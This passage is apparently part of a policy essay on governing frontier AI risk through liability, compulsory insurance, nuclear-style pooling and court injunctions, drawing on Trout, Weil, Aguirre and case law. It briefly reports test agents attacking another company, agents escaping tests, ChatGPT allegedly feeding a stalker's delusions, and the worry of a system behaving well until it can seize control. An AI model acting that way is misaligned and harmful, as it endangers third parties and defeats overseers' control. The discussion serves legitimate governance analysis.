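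Juries would have to choose between the parties' experts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* objects that a system based on liability lets judges and juries with no particular expertise write the first substantive standards for AI. Weil thinks juries' errors matter little if they are unbiased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But if a developer can't pay the largest awards, the average amount it expects to pay will be too low. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, and nine juries in ten award nothing while the tenth awards $1 trillion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $200 billion expects to pay only $20 billion on average.

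A statute could leave juries less to decide. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a fixed formula that increases damages for each listed warning sign that the AI's behaviour shows. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree and should not count equally, though he would welcome a better formula whose quantities juries could estimate more easily. The statute would also have to set a value on the lives of the people a catastrophe would kill, and stop courts in different states from making a developer pay twice for the same risk.

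In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that punitive damages would make developers safer even then. He argues that the signal from such damages would be so indirect and unreliable that developers might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety. He proposes that the government charge a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts who are paid for honest and informative answers. The developer in the example would pay $1 billion at the start, without an earlier accident or an award of 2,000 times the victim's loss.

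Weil prefers liability to such a tax because he thinks nobody can yet measure a system's risk before deployment, whereas an accident reveals more about it. But his own rule limits that advantage, because he wants the court to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it beforehand, and the accident may only help evaluators choose which dangers to examine. If experts can make that estimate for a court, they should be able to make a similar one for a regulator before the developer proceeds. The court would still have the system's records and the developer's internal warnings, which a regulator might not have seen.

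## Insurance as a condition of development

A legislature could also have private insurers price the risk before a developer proceeds. Most countries require drivers to have insurance, so a driver whom every insurer refuses cannot legally drive. Weil wants AI developers to carry compulsory insurance. Under a strict version of that rule, a developer could not train or run a system subject to the rule without insurance. An insurer would estimate the risk, then either decline or offer insurance at a premium and with conditions. If every insurer declined, they would in effect have banned the system.

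In the hypothetical example of the $2 trillion accident, a company went ahead because its leaders estimated the odds of it at one in ten thousand. An insurer that estimated them at one in a hundred would base the premium on its own estimate, and the company would have to pay that premium every year whether or not anything went wrong.

The price of insurance alone would rarely stop a project, though. Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover, roughly the most that commercial insurers could offer one company. If there is a one in a hundred chance of a claim for the full amount, the insurer expects to pay out $200 million. Even if it charged three times that to allow for uncertainty in the estimate, a company expecting a $10 billion profit would pay the $600 million and go ahead.

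An insurance requirement would stop this company only if insurers refused to cover it, which depends heavily on how much cover the law demands. According to Trout, all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so they could not cover a $2 trillion accident even if they pooled all of it. A legislature that required $2 trillion of cover would therefore be imposing the ban itself, whatever underwriters thought of the system.

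### What an insurer needs

Insurers make money by predicting their total losses. If 10,000 houses each have a 1% chance of burning down this year, and the fires are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 fires, give or take 10. In general, *n* such policies, each with a probability of loss *p*, produce *np* losses on average, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For five AI developers that each have a 1% chance of a ruinous accident, the average is 0.05 accidents and the standard deviation is 0.22. The insurer would probably collect premiums for years and then face a claim larger than all of them combined.

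The insurer also has to know *p*. Fire insurers have decades of claims to work from, while covered systems have almost no history of large losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that any history would soon go out of date. The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims would come from agents much less capable than the ones being insured this year.

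Insurers have priced risks with little data before by studying how an accident could happen. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer. But engineers understand how reactors fail, and reactor designs change slowly. For AI, Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums on tests of a system's performance, much as cyber insurers use simulated break-ins. Such tests should reveal common errors, but they are much less useful for estimating a one-in-2,000 chance that an agent attacks a power grid.

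Losses from AI are unlikely to be independent of one another. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single flaw could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day. Insuring only the developers would not avoid this problem, because they train similar models by similar methods, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

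Insurers can more easily cap their losses, since every policy has a limit. An insurer that sells $2 billion of cover can lose at most $2 billion, even if the AI system does $2 trillion of harm. The limit protects the insurer but does not reduce the danger to everyone else.

An insurer must be able to inspect what it insures. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that insures US reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium based on what it finds. An AI insurer would need to see unreleased models, internal test results and security arrangements. METR's visit to OpenAI shows that a developer can allow something like this, and a developer that could not operate without insurance would have little choice. Finding qualified inspectors may be harder, because nearly all the relevant experts work for the companies they would be inspecting.

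### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurance can also lead to accidents, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though he says it did not fund the research.

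His first condition is that something must already be distorting companies' decisions, or insurers would have nothing to correct. In frontier AI, he finds racing, overconfidence, and safety research that helps rivals as much as the company that pays for it. One developer's disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, and no single developer would bear all of that loss.

Insurers must then have the means and the motive to correct these distortions. Trout expects them to work hardest at this when they cover a few large companies for very large sums, because they cannot afford to wait and learn from claims. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record.

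He also thinks that strict liability helps. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping a client look careful, and critics of cyber insurance say that insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information. If fault does not matter, preventing the accident becomes the better investment. But an insurer would still gain if the logs that prove causation disappeared, so the statute would need to require their preservation.

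Insurers have a mixed record in Trout's historical cases. Before the attacks of September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, they excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Life insurers had been modelling epidemics for years before Covid-19 and came through it fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily, partly because courts ruled that policies they believed excluded pandemics did not.

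Cyber insurers did better with the 2017 NotPetya attack, which cost them about $3 billion. Claims that year still came to only 32.4% of premiums. Insurers had protected themselves with low coverage limits and many exclusions, so this is better evidence of their ability to stay profitable than of their ability to cover a catastrophe.

Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have identified, even with little data, but fail badly with those they have not thought of. He adds that governments and markets did not foresee the September 2001 attacks either. An AI insurer would know to ask about stolen models and engineered diseases, but few underwriters would have anticipated that about 700 of OpenAI's test agents would attack another company in 2026.

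#### Trout's recommendation

Trout recommends requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure, which insurers normally exclude. The developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because then no outside insurer would assess their risks. Trout thinks that requiring many businesses to carry about $100 million for all kinds of harm would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and would otherwise wait to see what claims came in.

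The market would not supply the deeper cover without help. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, but that insurers would not supply much more than $500 million. His requirement would then block development, which some campaigners want but he does not. He calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". He argues that governments should encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers fail to agree. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could easily pay.

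A mutual insurer would let competitors decide whether each developer could operate. Such peer pressure has worked in nuclear power, where the industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once brought about the removal of a plant owner's chief executive by taking warnings he had ignored to his board and the government regulator. But reactor operators were not competing for a prize that only one could win. AI developers might readily refuse cover to a reckless newcomer but be more lenient with a leading company that would soon vote on their own cover.

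### The nuclear precedent

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were refusing to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the Act's cap on liability helped encourage private investment. Congress was trying to get a dangerous industry started, which is the opposite of what campaigners against AGI want from insurance.

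The Price-Anderson Act channels claims to one source of money. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a release of radiation, the plant operator's cover pays, so the supplier does not need its own nuclear policy and victims do not have to work out which company to sue. After a serious enough accident, the operator must give up most of its defences, which makes its liability close to strict. Ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

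The money comes in layers, which eCFR (2026), a continuously updated online version of federal regulations, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) set out:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158.026 million per reactor | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75 billion |
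| **Total** | | **$16.26 billion** |

*Catastrophic Liability* describes the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. That description fits only the first layer, since most of the money would come from other reactor owners after an accident. If the $16 billion ran out, the operator would owe nothing more, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide further relief.

A reactor's owner has to pay at most $24.714 million a year for one accident, so collecting the full second layer would take seven annual payments. The statute, as published by OpenJurist, lets the NRC speed this up by reinsuring or guaranteeing the payments if private money will not be available in time. If the NRC pays on an owner's behalf, it gains a claim on the owner's property. If the owner can afford to repay the money but does not do so within 120 days of being told to, it faces a 30-day suspension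 of its licence and could then lose the licence.

Congress added the second layer in 1975, giving every operator a financial stake in the others' safety. But Trout notes that operators did not create an effective body to police one another until after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The possibility of having to pay for another operator's accident seems to have motivated them less than an actual accident did. This is a discouraging precedent for proposals to make frontier developers share the cost of each other's disasters afterwards.

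Nuclear insurance is a legal condition of operating. The owner must prove to the NRC that it is insured and give at least 30 days' notice before a policy ends, unless it files other proof. The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence if the protection is inadequate. However, an owner may show that it has enough resources of its own instead of buying insurance. If Congress copied that rule for AI, the richest developers could avoid insurers entirely, so Trout's ban on captives would have to apply to self-funding as well.

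The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. Trout's estimate for AI catastrophe cover is at least 27 times higher, which probably reflects both how little underwriters know about the risk and how large they think it is.

Three Mile Island has been the scheme's main test. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses within days, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. No US accident has come near the cap. By comparison, Japan's government has estimated the full cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including clean-up, at more than ¥20 trillion (well over $100 billion).

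Private insurers have also been slow to take on more of the risk. According to the American Nuclear Society, the first layer of insurance rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, but Trout says the insurers' maximum is not much higher than in 1957 after inflation. Europe relies on governments too. Tran explains that the Paris Convention on nuclear liability combines at least €700 million of private insurance with at least €500 million of national cover and €300 million backed by several states.

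### Capped or uncapped liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that AI developers' liability follow the nuclear model. Developers would bear strict, limited and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Aguirre also proposes strict liability, but makes it joint and several and does not cap it.

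Exclusive liability makes better use of scarce insurance. Suppose a covered system could do $10 billion of damage, and a developer, a reseller and a cloud provider could each have to pay all of it. If each buys full cover, insurers must commit $30 billion to a $10 billion accident. If only the developer is liable, they commit $10 billion and can use the other $20 billion elsewhere. But the cloud provider then no longer has a reason to turn away a reckless developer, so under Trout's plan the insurer alone would have to do so.

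No insurer will promise to pay an unlimited amount, so a law requiring developers to insure their whole liability would have to cap that liability. Trout argues that the public would lose little from a cap, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. If the cap is well above that limit and insurance backs it, victims can recover more than they could now. He also thinks that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would reduce how much developers do without making them more careful. That reduction is a reason to raise the cap if the goal is to have fewer covered systems.

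How much a liability cap weakens deterrence depends on the developer's wealth. Suppose a developer with $1 trillion to lose builds the earlier system, which has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. Without a cap, the developer expects to lose $10 billion. With a $200 billion cap, it expects to lose $2 billion, and with a $16 billion cap, about the size of the nuclear cap, only $160 million. A developer worth $10 billion expects to lose $100 million in all three cases. A low cap therefore helps the largest companies most, which are also the most likely to build AGI.

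A legislature could avoid most of this drawback by capping the insurance instead of the liability, for example by requiring $20 billion of cover and leaving the developer liable for everything above it. Either cap limits the insurer's loss. Weil, as Trout reports, would prefer the insurance to pay only after the developer has exhausted its own assets, so that all of those assets remain at risk. Trout's remaining reason for a cap is that frontier AI may bring wide public benefits, which justify keeping premiums affordable. That will not persuade people who think tools without strong autonomy could provide those benefits.

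Either version must define which events count. In nuclear law, operators lose their defences only if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and it decided that Three Mile Island was not one. Tran expects similar disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Whether an event "easily could have" caused a catastrophe seems especially likely to be litigated.

### What insurers cover now

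Insurers have spent the past year moving away from covering AI risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for US policies, introduced three generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk as saying that they let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure".

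The exclusions are short and very broad. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for products and completed work removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A second form removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, and the broadest form removes cover for all three kinds of harm. The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text and code. A frontier developer whose policy contained the broadest form would have almost no general liability cover for its main business.

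Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that by 31 July 2026 the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings, 2,369 of them already in force. These records show that insurers can use the wording, but not how many policies contain it. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. He argued that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hesitate for fear of losing customers, or will cover AI for an extra premium.

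Two other exclusions would affect the liability schemes that campaigners propose. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers' policies, which applies to developing AI as well as using it. An executive whose policy included this exclusion would be exposed to personal liability even if no statute restricted her insurance. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new standard exclusion for punitive damages, under which a developer would have to use its own money to pay the punitive damages Weil proposes for uninsurable risk.

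The AI exclusions do not show that underwriters have studied AI catastrophes and judged them too likely to insure. Many of the excluded losses are mundane. Rosanes explains that a building contractor could lose cover for a job because it used AI to prepare one estimate. Ordinary policies already left catastrophes largely uncovered, because insurers routinely exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

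Insurers still cover a good deal of AI risk by accident. Trout and colleagues say most of insurers' exposure to it is "silent", meaning that older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Cyber insurance began the same way, before insurers excluded cyber risk from general policies and sold separate cover for it. AI may follow that path, but the law firm Fenwick finds that insurers exclude AI more often than they explicitly agree to cover it.

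Some insurers do sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and newer firms cover businesses that use AI agents. Policies on sale in 2025 typically had limits of tens of millions of dollars at most. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a sixth of Trout's minimum.

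#### The July 2026 blueprint

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is a plan for expanding this market. Its contributors include Weil and people from insurers, brokers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, not all of whom endorse every claim. They think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data on incidents, agree on standards and learn to test AI systems. They describe insurance as a way to enable new technology and want to remove obstacles to using agents.

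However, their evidence on losses shows that the worst incidents have progressed from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, and that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. Underwriters may not have noticed these trends. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

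The plan also leaves out most of the insurance a covered system's developer would need. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks they cannot yet insure, such as losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model. For loss of control, engineered weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure, they propose special arrangements, which could include a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds or a government backstop. If Congress required several billion dollars of catastrophe cover now, developers probably could not buy it, and the requirement would work as a ban until those arrangements existed.

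### Whether the barrier would last

Mandatory insurance blocks a developer only if every insurer refuses to cover it, and the one that accepts may be the one that most underestimated the danger. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little in order to win customers and gather data on losses. An underwriter who earns credit for new business may also have left before the claims arrive. Trout would accept only insurers with a high financial rating, which guards against insurers that cannot pay but not fully against those that misjudge the risk. A single pool, as in nuclear insurance, prevents developers from shopping around but makes their cover depend on one organisation's judgement.

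Even a cautious insurer would not assess exactly the risk that campaigners care about, because its loss stops at the policy limit. With a $20 billion policy, it has no financial reason to distinguish a $20 billion accident from a $5 trillion one. Trout answers that measures against insurable disasters should also reduce the chance of worse ones. That is plausible for better security, but less plausible when the danger is a system that behaves well until it can take control.

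Insurers would also have to assess the risk before there is a finished model to test, because an insurance requirement can prevent dangerous training only if it applies before training starts. An insurer could offer provisional cover based on the developer's plans and security, then decide again before release. But a finished model would still exist after its policy lapsed, so a regulator would have to make sure that nobody ran it.

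Insurers may also find it hard to tell careful developers from careless ones. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue this from the record of cyber insurance, and Trout largely agrees. He replies that insurers can still use crude measures, such as charging companies more if their operations are larger. This would discourage activity, as Aguirre wants, but a developer that spent heavily on safety would recover little of that money through a lower premium.

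Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers found that when the state began enforcing a requirement for financial cover against environmental damage, about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately and pollution fell sharply. The largest producers, which accounted for most of the output, carried on much as before. A modest requirement for AI developers could likewise remove poorly funded start-ups without slowing the companies closest to AGI. That would still be a real gain if one of those start-ups was about to release something dangerous.

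An insurance requirement large enough to stop those companies would bring demands for public money. After the attacks of September 2001 made affordable terrorism cover scarce, Congress agreed to pay most of the insured losses from any very large future attack. The government charges insurers no premium in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through surcharges on policies. Insurers returned to the market, as Congress intended.

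If the government supplied the cover that insurers would not, an insurance requirement would no longer hold back AI development. Suppose the law requires $200 billion of cover, insurers offer $20 billion, and the government provides the other $180 billion free. A project that could not lawfully begin can now go ahead. If the system has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, the free cover is also a subsidy worth $1.8 billion a year. The government could charge for the cover, as Trout proposes with his fee for large training runs, but public insurers find it hard to charge enough. The US flood insurance programme owes the Treasury more than $20 billion, partly because it undercharged many homeowners for their risk.

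Frontier developers would be in a strong position to ask for a government backstop. Trout observes that administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as critical to national security and the economy. If Congress wanted insurance to hold developers back, it would have to refuse the backstop just when they could show that no private insurer would cover them.

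## Court orders that stop development before harm

A court can use an injunction to order a developer to stop, while damages and insurance leave that decision to the developer. If the company ignores the order, a judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose fines that grow each day. Under the federal rules, the order also binds company officers who know about it, so they could go to jail for disobeying it.

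The other reason to add injunctions is that damages come only after the harm, when the dead cannot be compensated and, in the worst case, no court is left to award anything. Aguirre argues that once a company has built a system at great expense, it will face enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. This is a reason for judges to halt training as well as release.

### What a plaintiff must show now

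To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or threatened injury, a causal link between it and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a favourable ruling would remedy the injury. In *Clapper v Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said that a future injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough. It held that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance lacked standing, because the harm they feared depended on a series of speculative events. A plaintiff who fears a training run relies on a similar series. The run must produce a dangerous system, the system must escape or somebody must misuse it, and the harm must then reach the plaintiff.

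Courts are more receptive to suits over future harm when the danger is tied to a particular place. In 2024 a federal appeals court let three non-profits challenge a licensing exemption for a Californian nuclear plant because, as Justia summarises the ruling, they alleged "non-speculative potential harm". In June 2026 the same court rejected a suit by young people against presidential orders promoting fossil fuels. According to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths' Climate Change Suit* (2026), the court found that their injuries were too speculative to trace to the orders and that the relief they wanted was beyond a court's power. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe is closer to the second group, because the danger doesn't depend on where they live.

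A plaintiff with standing must then justify the remedy. *eBay v MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, sets four requirements for a permanent injunction:

- The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury, or will suffer one.
- Money would not be an adequate remedy.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides favours an order.
- An order would not harm the public interest.

The second requirement is easy to meet if the threatened injury is death. The developer would contest the others, citing the billions of dollars in equipment that would sit idle and the medical research its system might speed up.

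A full trial can take years and a training run may take months, so the plaintiff would need a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial ends. Under *Winter v NRDC* (2008), the plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Read literally, that rules out an order against a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, however large the disaster. Private plaintiffs must normally also post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong, which few campaign groups could afford for a frontier training run. The federal government is exempt from the security requirement.

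### Negligence and nuisance

The plaintiff also needs a legal wrong. In *The Black Hole Case*, Eric Johnson (2009) asks whether a court can forbid an activity simply because it is unreasonably dangerous. Courts seldom do, partly because negligence is not a completed wrong until it injures somebody, so a person who drives carelessly all day owes nothing if nobody is hurt. But courts routinely issue orders against future risks in domestic violence and trade secret cases, often under statutes that specifically authorize them. A legislature could pass a similar statute for AI.

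The most helpful precedent for a plaintiff is the Sixth Circuit's *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & O. Ry. Co* (1946). A Kentucky mining company planned to remove the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railway. Mining engineers split four to four on whether this was dangerous. The trial judge refused an injunction, reasoning that a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The appeals court wrote that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds" and ordered the injunction.

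Applied literally, that sentence would close every airport. The outcome probably depended more on how little money was at stake. The disputed coal came to at most 30,000 tons, and the company and its landlord together stood to make about 60 cents a ton, or $18,000. Part of the mountain had also already slid onto the track 600 feet away. An AI developer would have far more to lose, and its opponents might have no similar earlier accident to show the judge.

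Nuisance law is another possible basis for such an order. A private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of land, and courts can stop an "anticipatory" nuisance before it happens if the harm is sufficiently probable. In *Village of Wilsonville v SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a chemical waste site and made its owner dig up the waste, although the feared explosions and leaks had not happened. One judge wrote in a separate opinion that a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. A plaintiff seeking to stop AI development would need that principle, but it did not become the rule.

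A public nuisance interferes with a right that everyone shares, such as public health. An individual can usually sue only after suffering a different kind of harm from everyone else, so the natural plaintiff is a state. In a 2026 complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs asks a court to forbid certain practices in the state and to end what it calls a dangerous public nuisance. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law covers products. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to opioid marketing.

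Individuals have also sued. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident explains that he wanted a federal court to keep the product out of the state until OpenAI showed it had adequate safety measures. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a narrower claim. The plaintiff says ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions, fears it will do so again after the stalker's release, and wants OpenAI to stop offering therapy through it. This plaintiff can name the person who poses the threat, which makes standing much easier to establish. But an order that stops one use of a product would not stop a company from training its next model.

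### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. They said the collider might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, a "strangelet" that would convert the planet into strange matter, or a magnetic monopole that would set off another runaway reaction. The collider belongs to CERN, a European research organisation with treaty immunity from the Swiss and French courts. The plaintiffs therefore also sued the US agencies that had helped pay for it, arguing that the agencies should have prepared an environmental impact statement.

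The government submitted a CERN safety review that found "no basis for any concerns". Three physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, filed a brief against the suit. The case for safety was strong, but Johnson shows that the reasons given for it kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists found that CERN's new collider might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN then relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned that theory in 2004. By 2008 the argument was that slow-growing black holes would be harmless, and that faster-growing ones would already have destroyed certain white dwarf stars that still exist.

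No court weighed any of this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) dismissed the suit because the law requires an impact statement only for a "major Federal action", and the US had paid about 9% of the construction cost ($531 million of $5.84 billion) and had no vote in running the collider. The collider had been running at record energies for months when the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal because Wagner lacked standing. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and a ruling in his favour would have changed nothing because the US agencies did not control the collider and he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

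Two of those obstacles would be smaller in a suit over an American training run. A court could order the developer itself to stop, and the plaintiff could cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of danger, whereas nobody had ever seen an accelerator make a black hole. The developer would also have no equivalent to the evidence that stars had survived collisions like the accelerator's.

Hugging Face would still have to show that the company's agents were likely to attack it again. In *City of Los Angeles v Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court denied an injunction to a man police had choked during a traffic stop, because he could not show that they would probably do it to him again. The environmental claim would be even weaker than Wagner's, since a privately funded training run usually involves less federal money than the collider did.

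### The suit against engineered bacteria

In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*, a 1985 D.C. Circuit case, environmental groups won a halt to a planned experiment. Two scientists at Berkeley wanted to spray potatoes and other crops with bacteria they had engineered to protect the plants from frost. It would have been the first deliberate release of such organisms approved by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose advisers had voted 19 to 0 in favour. A judge stopped the experiment on 18 May 1984, a week before it was due to start.

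The appeals court upheld that order without deciding whether the bacteria were dangerous. The NIH had to assess the environmental effects before it gave approval, but it addressed the main worry, that the bacteria would spread, in a single sentence. It wrote that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but did not consider what the survivors might do. The court could therefore find a legal failure from the agency's records alone. It stopped the University of California as well as the agency, because the university could not lawfully proceed without a valid approval.

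The order also lasted only until the NIH completed a proper assessment, and the appeals court removed a wider ban on approving other releases. Regulators later carried out such an assessment. According to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's permit for a similar test, and researchers sprayed the first plots in 1987.

This route would be harder today. The *Heckler* court treated the missing assessment itself as an irreparable injury, but in *Monsanto v Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in environmental cases must meet the full four-part test. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), it told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews. A more basic problem is that an AI developer generally needs no federal approval to train a model, so a court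 has no approval to find invalid. Aguirre's later regulatory stage would change this by requiring developers of covered systems to get permission before training.

### Making Aguirre's clause usable

Aguirre would let courts halt systems with "a high risk of public harm". To apply that phrase, a judge would need to know how high the risk must be and how certain the evidence must be.

A court could apply the usual civil standard of proof to the existence of a risk. For example, a statute might require the plaintiff to show that a training run probably carries at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. This would avoid the difficulty in *Winter*, because the plaintiff would not have to show that the deaths themselves were likely.

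To choose the number, legislators could compare the expected benefit of a halt with its cost. A halt is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of disaster if the developer proceeds now, *r* is the share of that risk the halt would remove, *H* is the harm and *C* is the cost of waiting. Suppose the harm is $1 trillion, a six-month halt costs $2 billion, and the developer could use the time to halve the risk. The halt is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 0.4%. If the developer would learn nothing in six months, *r* is close to zero and the halt mostly postpones the danger.

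Judges should not redo this calculation in each case, because small changes in the guesses can reverse the answer. Judge Richard Posner estimated that an earlier collider on Long Island would cost society $100 million more than it was worth when he included a tiny risk of extinction. Johnson made two of Posner's guesses somewhat more favourable, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

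The judge should also allow for the chance that an expert's reasoning is wrong, a point Johnson takes from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose the developer's expert calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about 1 in 10,000. That is 100,000 times the expert's figure, though still too low to justify the halt in the example.

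Most orders would probably have to rest on simpler triggers. A judge can establish within days that a developer started training without an approved safety case, switched off its monitoring, or, after agents escaped from a test, resumed it without fixing the cause. These triggers would work like the missing assessment in *Heckler*. They would not cover a danger that nobody had thought to regulate, so the statute should also keep the risk-based test.

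The best plaintiff would be a federal agency, which can sue to enforce federal law without showing that it has been injured. State attorneys general should have the same power, because an agency may be unwilling to confront a company the government depends on. Congress cannot give everyone standing, since the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021) that a private plaintiff needs a concrete injury even when a statute creates the right to sue. State courts do not have to follow that rule, so a state could let its residents sue there. It would then need a way to dismiss weak claims quickly, or developers would use them to delay their rivals.

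None of these plaintiffs can stop a training run they don't know about. The statute would have to make developers notify the agency before training a covered system, protect employees who report a violation, and let the judge see test results privately. It should also provide for independent experts, because a preliminary hearing can take place within about ten days of notice, and METR's researchers needed six days at OpenAI to study one incident.

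The court must also specify how the order ends. It could expire after 90 days unless the agency proved its case again, or end when an independent evaluator confirmed that the developer had met stated conditions. While the order is in force, the developer would have to secure the partly trained model, since stopping training does not prevent anyone from copying or using it.

### Objections to letting judges decide

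Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode* called the collider suit an attempted "judicial veto" of valuable research. Judges have little training in such subjects, and the *Daubert* tests for expert evidence may not help them, because the plaintiff wants to stop the experiment that would test the theory, and many of the experts whose acceptance counts work for the industry being sued.

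Johnson replies that judges can examine the people instead of the physics, asking whether the underlying theory is new and changing quickly, whether the safety work is likely to contain mistakes, whether the organisation discourages doubt, and who would lose money or status by admitting a danger. Courts are good at such questions. The inquiry into the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that struck the wing. The method could also stop safe projects. Johnson thought CERN seemed likely to do badly under it, but CERN's collider has since run for years without harming anyone. The method is better suited to deciding whether a developer must answer more questions than to deciding whether to ban a system permanently.

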